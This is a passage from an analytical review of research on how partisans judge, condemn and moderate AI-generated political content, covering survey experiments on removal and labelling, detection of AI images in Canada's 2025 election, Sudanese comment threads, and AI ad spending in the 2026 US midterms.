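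The two projects' results may differ because they asked about different conduct. The University at Albany describes Lee-Geiller's subject as campaigns using AI to communicate with voters, which could mean anything from a translated leaflet to a forged recording. Jungherr and colleagues asked specifically about invented footage of opponents. A vaguer description leaves people to guess more about what the campaign did, and partisans will probably guess more generously about their own side. If this is right, bias should shrink as the description becomes more specific. An experimenter could test that by telling some people only that a campaign "uses AI" and giving others an exact account of the invented footage.

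The decline among Democrats also helps interpret the surveys by Labarre and Christoffersen, in which people who thought they had seen more synthetic campaign material had less confidence in elections. Those surveys could not show whether that belief or the lower confidence came first. The experiment randomly assigned who read about fakes, so among Democrats at least, the story itself must have caused the decline, unless the decline was a statistical accident. The effect was small, at 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but participants read only one paragraph, whereas voters in the 2026 midterms may have seen such stories every week.

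News about deepfakes could also make partisans like each other less. Political scientists call the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one affective polarisation. *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (*Social Science Computer Review*, 2025) examines whether news about the other party's growing use of deepfakes widens this gap, and whether the effect differs for political coalitions, parties and leaders. The distinction is useful because a voter may be furious with the leader who posted a video but feel no differently about the party.

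The party ratings that Jungherr and colleagues collected allow a rough version of the same test:

| Own party's rating minus the other party's | Read nothing | Read about the other party's fakes | Read about own party's fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.28 |
| Republicans | 2.81 | 2.89 | 3.14 |

News about the other side's fakes widened the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by less than a tenth of a point among both Democrats and Republicans. The only sizeable change was among Republicans who read about their own party's fakes. It combines the unexpected fall in their rating of Democrats with a small rise in their rating of Republicans, so it could also be due to chance. If the change is real, accusing a party of deception may rally its supporters more than it shames them.

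### Naming, condemning and punishing

The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Clementson asked whether a politician was deceptive, and partisans' answers depended on his party even when he had not been evasive. Jungherr and colleagues described the conduct to everyone and asked whether it was wrong. Partisans mostly agreed that it was, though they were somewhat more lenient toward their own party. The conduct barely changed people's ratings of the party responsible.

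This order may reflect how hard each answer is for a partisan to give. Agreeing that campaigns should not use AI to make fakes is easy, since it applies to both sides. Calling one's own politician deceptive is more uncomfortable, and a partisan can often avoid it by calling the content satire or pointing out that the words were accurate. Lowering one's opinion of the party is harder still, and for most partisans the alternative is a party they rate three points lower. A Democrat who rated the Democratic Party a full point lower for making fakes would still prefer it to the Republicans by more than two points.

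People don't account for party when they predict their own reactions. Those who told Verasight that they would be less likely to support a candidate who used AI were imagining a candidate with no party or opponent. When Jungherr and colleagues identified the offender's party, the penalty disappeared, although they measured ratings of parties, not support for a candidate.

Participants put some of the blame on the technology. In the study whose stories accused all parties, 38% of those who read about fictional videos wanted the development and use of powerful AI "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", compared with 29% of those who read nothing. In the partisan experiment, support for a ban among Democrats rose from 28% to about 35% after reading that Democrats were responsible, and to about 40% after reading that Republicans were. Support among Republicans and independents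 did not change significantly. Democrats who blame AI for a fake video made by their own side can object to it without holding any Democrat responsible.

Jungherr and colleagues think this creates a bad incentive, because a campaign may gain from making fakes while the public's anger falls on AI companies and regulators. They add that public support for regulation often fails to produce it, as with gun control in the United States. Because they measured reactions to a single story, they can't rule out that a party that makes fakes for years slowly loses its reputation, or that voters slowly lose faith in elections.

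If voters tolerate deception by their own side because punishing it would help the other party, they should punish fakes more readily in a primary election. A Georgia Republican who disliked the Ossoff deepfake could have voted for Derek Dooley over Mike Collins without helping a Democrat, and Dooley's aide evidently hoped that some would. An experiment could describe the same fake to two groups of Republicans, then ask one group to choose between Collins and another Republican and the other to choose between Collins and Ossoff. If the fake reduced Collins's support only in the first contest, that would be good evidence that partisans disapprove of their own side's deception but tolerate it because they like the alternative less.

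## Experiments on whether false or synthetic content should be removed or labelled

People can condemn a fake video without wanting a platform to remove it, so experiments on condemnation cannot establish what they want platforms to do. The most careful experiment on that question did not involve AI. Appel and colleagues ran it in summer 2021 as part of a national survey by the polling company Ipsos, and analysed answers from 673 Democrats and 447 Republicans.

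Most of the headlines came from Snopes, a fact-checking site, and each was laid out like a Facebook post with a picture. One that favoured Republicans claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. One that favoured Democrats claimed that Donald Trump had once evicted a disabled veteran for owning a small therapy dog. Each respondent saw one headline from each side, in random order, with a note that fact-checkers had established that it was false.

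Respondents then chose whether the platform should remove or keep the headline. They also said whether they would call its removal "censorship", whether they would anonymously report it as harmful, and how accurate they thought it was. The note was meant to remove factual disagreement from the comparison.

### Separating the preference gap from party promotion

Appel and colleagues fitted this regression to the answers:

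removal = γ₁·Dem + γ₂·Rep + β₁·(Dem × ProDem) + β₂·(Rep × ProRep) + error

Removal is 1 if the respondent wants the headline removed and 0 if not. Dem and Rep are 1 for members of that party and 0 for everyone else, while ProDem and ProRep mark which side the headline favours. For a Democrat reading a headline that favours Republicans, every term except γ₁ is zero, so γ₁ is the share of Democrats who would remove a falsehood that hurts their side. For a headline that favours Democrats, the share is γ₁ + β₁. The Republican terms work the same way.

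Party promotion appears as a negative β, and the preference gap is the difference between γ₁ and γ₂. The table gives the shares from the regression for all three questions.

| | Democrats, headline hurts their side | Democrats, headline helps their side | Republicans, headline hurts their side | Republicans, headline helps their side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would remove it | 75% | 64% | 34% | 34% |
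| Would report it as harmful | 56% | 43% | 25% | 28% |
| Would call its removal censorship | 28% | 29% | 65% | 65% |

The censorship figures exclude people who answered "don't know", roughly a fifth of the total. Neither party's view of what counts as censorship depended on which side the headline helped.

### How much depends on who benefits

For headlines that hurt Democrats, 75% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans favoured removal, a gap of 41 points. For headlines that hurt Republicans, the figures were 64% and 34%, a gap of 30 points. The gap therefore averaged about 35 points and shifted by 5 or 6 points in either direction depending on which party benefited. Party promotion alone doesn't explain this, because it would make Republicans more eager than Democrats to remove falsehoods about Republicans. Democrats were more likely to favour removal for 17 of the 18 headlines. The exception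 was a headline favouring Democrats, which 49% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats would have removed, but only about 130 people judged it, so the difference could easily be chance.

The finding that only Democrats engage in party promotion is much less secure, because it depends on the two sets of headlines being equally bad. Suppose that, apart from any partisan bias, people in both parties were 5.5 points more willing to remove the headlines that hurt Democrats. A partisan bias of 5.5 points in each party would then produce exactly the published pattern. Appel and colleagues tried to match the two sets, but they pretested the headlines on only 20 people. One headline accused Biden of uttering a racial slur in a recorded speech. No headline that hurt Republicans was quite like it, and two of the milder ones claimed that Melania Trump had her own bedroom on Air Force One and that Senator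 Ted Cruz had wrongly credited a line to Shakespeare.

The choice of headlines also affects the margin of error. Republican support for removal ranged from 14% to 58%, and both extremes were headlines that favoured Democrats. If the 18 headlines are treated as a sample of the false political headlines people might see, the spread between them implies a margin of error of about 11 points on the Democrats' party promotion and about 12 on the Republicans'. The Democrats' estimate of 11 points barely exceeds its margin, and the Republicans' estimate of zero is compatible with a bias just as large. The preference gap is three times the size of these margins, so this uncertainty does not call it into question.

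### Respondents who still believed the headlines

Despite the note, respondents rated about 20% of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate. Democrats believed 25% of the headlines that helped their side and 11% of those that hurt it, while Republicans believed 32% and 21%. This fact gap, 14 points for Democrats and 11 for Republicans, could be mistaken for party promotion. Appel and colleagues checked their results in three ways.

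The first check used only answers from people who rated the headline inaccurate, which kept 81% of the Democrats' answers and 72% of the Republicans'. In this subset, Democrats would remove 79% of headlines that hurt their side and 72% of those that helped it, while Republicans would remove 40% and 43%, respectively. The preference gap barely changed, but party promotion among Democrats fell from 11 points to 7. The people who remained resembled the full sample in age, sex, income and education, but they may have trusted fact-checkers more, which the survey did not measure.

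The next check kept only eight headlines, which both parties rated about equally inaccurate on average. Averaging the published figures for those eight, Democrats would remove 79% of the headlines that hurt their side and 71% of those that helped it, while Republicans would remove 41% and 39%. This check keeps every respondent, but with only four headlines on each side, one unusual headline can shift the result by several points. Some respondents also believed a headline that their party, on average, rated inaccurate.

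The last check was a mediation analysis, which split Democrats' party promotion into a part that passes through belief in the headline and a part that does not. Democrats find a headline more accurate when it helps their side, and people who find a headline more accurate are less inclined to remove it. One regression estimates the first link. Another estimates the second, along with the party promotion that remains among Democrats who rate accuracy equally. Without survey weights, Democrats' party promotion was about 10 points, of which 6.5 passed through belief and 3.9 did not.

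That remainder is fragile. When Appel and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income and other traits, it was 3.2 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). Their supplement calls the effect "fully mediated" by accuracy in that version, which is too strong, because the estimate hardly changed and the adjustment cut the number of answers from 1,302 to 995. When they reduced the accuracy scale to accurate or inaccurate, about 5 points remained and the result was significant. But that version combines "not very accurate" and "not at all accurate", so the remainder probably still includes some factual disagreement. Every version also assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both belief and the wish to remove a headline, which random assignment of headlines cannot guarantee.

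The preference gap clearly supports the claim that the parties disagree about more than facts, since differences in belief accounted for only about 4 of its 36 points in the mediation analysis. Party promotion among Democrats is a smaller effect, perhaps 3 to 8 points, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero in some reasonable analyses.

The order of the questions may also matter. Among people judging their first headline, Democrats showed 16 points of party promotion if they answered the removal question before rating accuracy, and 7 if they rated accuracy first. For Republicans, the figures were 8 and −3. None of the differences between the two orders was significant, but all are consistent with people being fairer when they have just considered whether something is true. The results also suggest that Republicans may be less even-handed than the main result implies.

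### Why Republicans object to removal

The preference gap could come from deep-seated values or from what party leaders have told their supporters. Appel and colleagues note that a study about fifteen years earlier found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans, which suggests the difference can change. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Valuing Free Speech*, Berry tested the influence of leaders on 3,181 Americans. Participants read invented tweets from Democratic or Republican Senate leaders that called for national unity and for either more or less regulation of speech. The tweets had no consistent effect on opinion in either party. But one tweet is a weak stimulus, and Berry accepts that years of repeated messages might change opinion.

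Party interest may also affect people's views about removal as a general policy. *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. A Republican who expects removal to fall mostly on Republicans has a partisan reason to oppose it, even for a headline that hurts Republicans. A Democrat with the same expectation has a partisan reason to support it. In the regression, this would look like a preference gap, because each side would treat all headlines alike.

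The gap between the parties in support for removing falsehoods may partly reflect party interest rather than principle. Appel and colleagues raise a version of this possibility, but their design cannot rule it out because it varies which party benefits from a headline, not which party benefits from the removal rule. An experimenter could tell some respondents that a proposed policy would mostly remove falsehoods favouring Democrats, and tell others that it would mostly remove those favouring Republicans. If the gap shrank or reversed in the first group, much of what looks like principle would be party interest.

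### From false headlines to AI fakes

These results may not fully apply to AI clips. The headlines were text with an ordinary picture, and a lifelike video may provoke stronger reactions. Appel and colleagues chose plain falsehoods, so respondents never had to decide whether something was a joke. A Republican who would leave up a false headline on free-speech grounds might object even more strongly to removing satire, and a Democrat who would remove the headline might leave up a parody. Nearly all of the headlines attacked the other party's politicians, so the experiment has little bearing on fakes that flatter a politician.

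Opinion may also have changed since 2021. When respondents read the experiment's note about "third party fact checkers", fact-checking was a routine part of Facebook. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States, so Americans might react to the note differently now.

Nobody appears to have published a replication with AI-generated political videos. The closest study of removal in general is *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, in which 2,564 people decided whether to remove posts denying election results, the Holocaust, climate change or the value of vaccines. Appel and colleagues cite a difference of about 30 points between the parties on removing Holocaust denial, which is close to the gap in their own study.

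Polls about deepfakes have found very different results. According to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 87% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans agreed in August 2025 that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes "just as they would pull down copyrighted music". A year earlier, YouGov (2024) found that 65% of adults would require popular websites to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content within three days of a complaint.

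The gap may be 7 points rather than 35 because Republicans see deepfakes as a special case, closer to theft of someone's face than to speech. That position is coherent, and the comparison with copyright encourages it. But the Boston University question also describes a victim and doesn't mention politics, so respondents could have been thinking of a singer or of themselves. Taken literally, the question would cover the sombrero video of Hakeem Jeffries, who never authorised the use of his face. It is hard to believe that 80% of Republicans want that video removed, given that nearly half of them approved of Trump posting an AI video of Barack Obama's arrest. Respondents in the 2021 experiment were judging a particular headline, and people agree more easily with a general rule, like those in other polls, before they see a specific example.

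### Labels about how an image was made and labels about harm

The Conversation's *It's not just about facts*, which summarizes the headline experiment for general readers, suggests that milder measures, such as showing a post to fewer people, might divide the parties less than removal. Politicians and platforms have discussed labels more than any other measure for AI content, and the parties seem to disagree little about them. In a poll taken after fake images of Taylor Swift spread on X, 72% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said public figures should clearly label AI-made or manipulated images, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans less confident than Democrats in spotting AI deepfakes*.

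*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether labels have any effect, run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in all. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. One post purported to show Trump confronting police officers during an arrest in New York. Participants first rated how likely they were to share or like the post. They then did an unrelated task, so that the label was no longer fresh in their minds, and rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

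Wittenberg and colleagues compared process labels, which identify how an image was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. In the first experiment, participants saw one of four labels or none. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which made the average person who saw it about as trusting as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. The "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and the "false" label by 0.23, although the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance.

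The second experiment combined the two approaches. Some participants read that the image was AI-generated, others that it was edited or digitally altered, and others nothing about its origin. Independently of this, half read that it could mislead people. A label with both the AI disclosure and the warning lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest drop in either experiment. But each part had a slightly smaller effect when the other was present, perhaps because many viewers already took "AI-generated" to mean "false".

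The labels had less effect on behaviour. The plain AI label made no clear difference to people's willingness to share a post in either experiment (−0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations), whereas the other three labels in the first experiment all reduced it. People share posts because they are amusing or make opponents look bad, and an AI label removes neither reason. Many people who shared Trump's sombrero videos presumably already knew they were fake. Both experiments measured stated intentions in a survey, so the labels may have even less effect in a real feed, where some people would miss them.

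Wittenberg and colleagues recorded participants' party beforehand and tested whether it altered the effect of the labels. They describe differences between groups of participants, including by age and digital literacy, as small and inconsistent across the two experiments. They do not report separate results for Democrats and Republicans, or whether a label lowered belief more when the image hurt the viewer's own party, a comparison needed to test the target effect. The political posts were balanced between Democratic and Republican figures, so the data might allow a rough estimate. But the researchers left out images that made serious allegations of personal misconduct, over which partisans would be most likely to disagree. They also did not ask what participants thought of the person who posted the image.

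Labels seem to affect policy arguments in text less than they affect images. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 people in which readers found messages about public policy just as persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Readers can judge a policy argument without knowing who wrote it, but a picture of an arrest has little value as evidence once the viewer knows that the arrest never happened.

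### Side effects of labels

A process label can also lead people to doubt things that are true. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested political news posts that paired AI-generated images with either true or false claims. Labelling the image lowered belief in the post and willingness to share it even when the claim was true. The Talarico ad similarly showed a fabricated performance of posts he really wrote. A more visible "AI-generated" label might have stopped viewers from thinking he read them aloud, but it might also have persuaded some that he never wrote them, a conclusion his supporters would have had the most reason to draw.

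Labelling some images can also make unlabelled ones look more genuine. The same experiments found this effect, as did *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, in which 877 people in Germany viewed twelve Instagram-style posts. In that study, "AI-generated" and "misleading" labels both reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, and unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much. If a platform labelled one party's fakes more reliably than the other's, the fakes with fewer labels would gain a little credibility, but this would matter only if the imbalance were large or lasted for years.

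The evidence is mixed. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which AI labels made people think humans had played less part in creating an image, but did not affect how true they thought it was or whether they intended to engage with it. The study labelled genuine images as well as AI ones, while Wittenberg and colleagues used only images that came with false claims, which gave their viewers more to doubt. *It Works When It Works*, the later study, also found only limited evidence that unlabelled images benefit from labels on others. Seeing a label made the next unlabelled image seem more genuine, but it also made people more suspicious in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

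Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Un)desirable shield*, put warning labels on AI-generated disinformation about Democratic and Republican candidates in the 2024 election. Among their 2,373 participants, seeing the labels increased how much people thought the labels affected them and the public. These perceptions may influence whether people support labelling, but they do not show that the labels corrected anyone's beliefs.

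The two approaches also require different decisions. A platform can label an image showing an opponent as Darth Vader "AI-generated" without deciding whether it is fair, but to label the Collins ad "misleading", someone would first have to reject the claim that it was satire. The campaign's supporters would probably dispute that decision even if they agreed that the ad was AI-generated.

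## What happens when synthetic political content circulates

In an experiment, researchers choose which fakes people see and can balance them between the parties, but campaigns and social media users have no reason to do so. To learn which fakes people see in practice and how they respond, researchers have to collect real posts and ads and give up control over who sees what.

### AI images in the 2025 Canadian election

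Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images about Canada's federal election from X, Bluesky and Reddit, dated from 24 April 2025, in the last days of the campaign, to 29 April, the day after the vote. A neural network trained on more than five million real and AI-generated images flagged 5.9% of the pictures as AI-generated. The researchers call all of these deepfakes, including pictures with no real person in them.

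A language model then estimated each account's political leaning from its five latest posts. The partisan gap mentioned earlier, 9.2% of images flagged for right-leaning accounts and 3.9% for left-leaning ones, is based on these estimates.

Another model sorted the flagged images into seven types. It labelled 49.4% of them benign or non-political, although the paper describes this share as "most". The model had to label mockery of a person or group "defamatory" and political satire "benign", but a picture of a party leader as a clown fits both. According to the study's abstract, fakes from right-leaning accounts were more often defamatory or conspiratorial, but some of that difference could come from how the model classified jokes.

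Few people saw most of these images. AI images made up 7.9% of the image posts on X but drew only 0.5% of the views, and the politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. The average AI image got roughly 6% as many views as the average other image. Realistic fabrications, which are the most likely to fool people, drew more views than most of the political types.

The low reach of fakes in Canada is weak evidence about their reach in the United States, because the Canadian fakes came mostly from accounts with small followings and the study left out video. The fake Schumer clip, a video posted by a president, got 23 million views.

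### Could the detector have created the partisan gap?

Livernoche and colleagues tested the detector on 1,057 real and 163 fake images from the same social media data. It was right about 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes, so it missed more than a fifth of the fakes and raised a false alarm on about 0.8% of real pictures. The share it flags is then:

flagged share = 0.779 × true share + 0.008 × (1 − true share)

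Solving this for the true share gives 10.9% for right-leaning accounts and 4.0% for left-leaning ones. If the detector has the same error rates on both sides, the real gap is about 7 points, not 5, because the detector misses more fakes from the side that posts more of them.

Detector errors could have created the gap only if their rates differed between left- and right-leaning accounts. For false alarms to explain the whole gap, the detector would have had to wrongly flag about 6.3% of the real images from right-leaning accounts, eight times its rate in the test. For missed fakes to explain it, the detector would have had to catch only about three in ten of the fakes from left-leaning accounts. Neither seems likely. The errors that Livernoche and colleagues describe are simple logo edits and overlays among the images labelled non-political. Left-leaning accounts posted more non-political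 content, so these errors would, if anything, inflate the left's figure.

Platform choice explains more of the partisan gap. On X, the detector flagged 9.70% of images from right-leaning accounts and 6.45% from left-leaning accounts as AI-generated. On Bluesky the figures were 1.71% and 1.95%, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, while 94% of the right-leaning posts came from X. If left-leaning accounts had split their posts between the platforms as right-leaning accounts did, their overall rate would have been about 6.2%, and the gap would have been 3 percentage points.

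The labelling of accounts could also have affected the gap. Five posts often contained no political clue, so the model marked many accounts "unknown". The caption on a fake attacking a Liberal leader provides such a clue, so posting political fakes may itself have made an account more likely to get a label. A hand check of 200 accounts found the labels accurate but could not rule this out.

Even a perfect count would show only who posted the images. The study does not report which party's politicians the images attacked or what anyone thought of the images.

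### Comments on a fake recording and a real one

Comments are a natural place to look for people's judgments of synthetic political content. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied them in Sudan, where the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces since April 2023.

In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted a recording on X in which al-Burhan appeared to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed read 106 of the most-liked comments and judged that 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it.

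That sounds like a public that is good at spotting fakes, but few of the commenters mentioned AI. Mohamed gave each distrustful comment between one and three themes:

| Theme in the distrustful comments | Share of themes | Probable number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the source | 37.0% | 54 |
| Facts that did not fit | 19.2% | 28 |
| Accepted the recording but rejected the story told about it | 16.4% | 24 |
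| Support for al-Burhan or his side | 15.1% | 22 |
| AI or fabrication | 10.3% | 15 |
| Other | 2.1% | 3 |

Mohamed writes that the AI theme appeared in 10.3% of the comments. The percentages add up to 100, though, and fit a total of 146 themes across 87 distrustful comments, so they appear to be shares of themes. That means about 15 of those 87 people, or 17%, said the recording was fabricated, which is still a small minority.

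The 24 commenters in the third row are more worrying. They either accepted the recording as real or raised no doubt about it, and objected only to Gould's caption. One argued that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned stood near military sites, so the army might as well use them. Counting the 10 people who trusted the post, about a third of the commenters did not question the fake recording, and some of them defended what the fake al-Burhan had said.

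Mohamed concludes that people accepted or rejected the fake mainly according to their politics. The comments are consistent with this but can't establish it, because the only evidence of a commenter's politics was the comment itself. Distrusting the source was also reasonable. Commenters pointed out that Gould's caption wrongly called al-Burhan the head of the Muslim Brotherhood, and a careful reader with no side in the war could have doubted the recording because of the same error.

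In Mohamed's other case, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him was an AI fake. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected his claim and 1.9% accepted it. Here the commenters did discuss AI, and nearly half of those who rejected the claim argued that AI could not have made the recording. One said that two voices overlapped in a way that AI could not yet manage, an argument that would be much weaker today.

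Unlike the denials that Grohmann and colleagues tested, Ardol's apparently did badly, perhaps because his audience already knew and disliked him.

Sudanese people were much less sure about a third case, in which supporters of the army claimed that the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti had died and that later videos of him were fakes. Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen one of these videos, and only 52.6% thought it was real. Calling the video a fake let people who hoped Hemedti was dead keep believing that he was.

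### The people who do not comment

Kelani and Lepadatu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence, misinformation and political polarization*, examined AI-generated images and videos about the 2024 US presidential election on X and users' comments on them. They describe the discussion as emotional, partisan and hostile towards political figures, with satire and humour among the recurring themes. They state that they did not measure effects on the audience.

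We would expect hostile comments even if most viewers were calm, because calm viewers have less reason to comment. If people who distrusted Gould's recording were about nine times as likely to comment as people who trusted it, an evenly divided audience would have produced the 87 distrustful and 10 trusting comments that Mohamed found. Nobody knows how much more likely they actually were to comment, so the comments are consistent with an audience that mostly saw through the fake and with one in which half the people believed it.

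Mohamed's method adds two more filters. Sorting by likes favours opinions popular among people who follow the argument, and X's algorithm had already chosen who saw the post. Share counts have a similar problem, because some people share a fake to mock or denounce it.

Comments are better evidence of why people hold a view than of how many people hold it. A single survey question would have missed the Sudanese commenters who believed the recording but rejected the caption. Researchers can find such a group by reading comments, then measure its size with a survey.

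### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American ads are easier to count because researchers can estimate what each one cost and often know who paid for it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. Twenty of them had first appeared since the beginning of April, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. The September figures below come from the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026).

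For October, Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) gives the party share of the ads, and EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the party share of the spending. The disclosure figure comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The November figures come from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

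| Date | AI ads found | Spending | From Republican sponsors | Without AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | not given | not given |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | over 80% of ads, 88% of spending | over 70% of ads |
| 12 November | not given | $187 million | 90% of ads | not given |

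(The 90% may really be a share of spending, since the share of ads is unlikely to have risen that far in a month.)

In September, pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the ads and 14% of the spending. The November spending total was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 election, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 on such ads in that election.

Higher ad spending explains only part of the Republican lead in these counts. In Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, $267 million went on ads for Republican candidates and $196 million on ads for Democrats, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The Republican share was 58%, far below the party's share of the AI spending. Democratic strategists seem to have held back from using AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the party had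 barely used it in ads, and that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs.

The Wesleyan group finds ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and having its staff look for AI visuals, so its counts can miss some. Disclosed ads are the easiest to find, so the true share without disclosure is probably higher than 69%. Subtle uses are the hardest to find, and if Democrats prefer those, the party gap is smaller than it looks. Greenwood (2026) notes in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the group also counts ads that are only partly AI-made. A few seconds of artificial scenery can therefore count as much as the fake Talarico.

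Republican-sponsored AI ads do not always target Democrats. Axios described AI ads in which Brad Raffensperger, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, showed his primary opponents firing guns wildly into the air. Ads supporting Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky showed his Republican challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole. The published figures do not divide the ads by target, so they do not show how many attacked Democrats.

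### What follows from unequal supply

When one party makes most of the content, a neutral rule will mostly affect that party. In September, 69% of the 164 ads, or about 113, did not disclose their use of AI. If sponsors of every kind skipped the disclosure equally often, about 90 of the undisclosed ads would be Republican and 12 would be pro-Democratic. An official who penalized every undisclosed ad without considering the sponsor would penalize about seven Republican ads for every pro-Democratic one. The lopsided total would not show whether the official was biased.

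The wording of a rule can also affect one party more than the other. Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, used AI to make the crowd look bigger in one of her ads. A ban on AI attacks on opponents would not cover that ad, but a ban on realistic fakes might. Both rules are neutral on paper, but the ban on attacks would probably affect Republicans more.

Unequal supply can also create a gap in public opinion. Take the earlier example of mirror-image bias (70% call a clip deceptive when it hits their own side, 40% when it hits the other). Now suppose that 80% of the clips in circulation hit Democrats. If people answer a general question about political AI clips by averaging over the ones they have seen, 64% of Democrats will call them deceptive (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40), against 46% of Republicans. The two parties are equally biased, yet a pollster would find an 18-point gap and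 might well conclude that Democrats are stricter. In general:

gap = difference in strictness + (share hitting Democrats − share hitting Republicans) × average target effect

With a balanced supply, the last term is zero.

Experience could widen the gap even without bias. A voter who has mostly seen fakes of Democrats has good reason to doubt the next damaging clip of a Democrat. Republicans could notice the same pattern, but they have less reason to dwell on it because the fakes rarely embarrass their side.

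This argument applies best to general questions, where people supply their own examples. When YouGov showed everyone the same three videos, the parties still disagreed by more than 50 points. Differences in what they had seen before would need a very large effect to explain that gap. In 2021, before AI ads were common, Appel and colleagues found their 35-point gap over removing false headlines, so experience of those ads cannot have caused it.

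A pollster could test the argument cheaply by asking people to describe the last AI-generated political clip they remember, and whom it attacked, before asking whether such clips are acceptable. If Democrats and Republicans who remembered a clip attacking their own side gave similar answers, much of the apparent difference in strictness between the parties would come from the clips each has seen.

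## What partisan disagreement means for the legitimacy of content moderation

Platforms, courts and election officials have to rule on clips like the Collins ad while the public disagrees about them. A decision-maker has legitimacy when people accept its right to decide, even if they dislike the decision. For example, a football fan accepts the referee's legitimacy if he thinks a penalty call was wrong but still wants the same referee to finish the match. People can also agree with a decision without accepting the decision-maker's authority. A Republican who is pleased that a platform left up the sombrero videos may reject its authority as soon as it removes a video he likes.

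Only people who dislike a decision can show whether they accept the process behind it, because those who like it have no reason to complain. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) reports an experiment that showed US Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants thought expert panels were more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected their judgments of legitimacy more than who had made it.

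These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes a better process will settle the argument. But the participants had no history with any of these bodies, and people might be more patient with a panel that had ruled against both parties for years. A moderator's fairness also matters separately from its perceived legitimacy, since people can reject a fair moderator and accept a biased one that flatters them.

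### From satire exemptions to verdicts that look partisan

A rule that restricts deception but exempts satire requires somebody to judge what the poster intended or how viewers will take the clip. Because partisans make that judgment differently depending on their side, some decisions are likely to look partisan to one side, whoever makes them.

Moderators can avoid judging intent or reception if a rule relies on features anyone can check. X's *Authenticity* (2025) rule takes this approach to parody accounts, which must carry a parody label, put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of their name and in their profile, and use a different picture from the person they imitate. Applied to individual clips, however, the same approach would let a campaign get an exemption by writing "satire" in a corner, while a real joke without the word would not qualify. Judgment is therefore necessary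 only when an exemption is meant to cover what is actually satire, as most are.

Meta's handling of a Hungarian video shows how uncertain that judgment can be. In November 2025 a Facebook page posted an apparently AI-generated clip of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, raging about campaign robocalls. Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about particular posts. According to the Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), the clip got over 100,000 views and more than 1,400 laughing reactions, and 209 users reported it. Meta told the Board that the video "seems intended for comedic effect" and so was unlikely to deceive the public.

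The second half of that reasoning does not follow from the first, since a sincere joke can still fool people. The laughing reactions don't settle whether the video fooled people either, because some viewers may have laughed at an obvious fake and others at a politician they believed had lost his temper. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network identified the poster as a member of Megafon, a network of influencers who support Fidesz, the party then in government. The Board never ruled, because the poster deleted the video.

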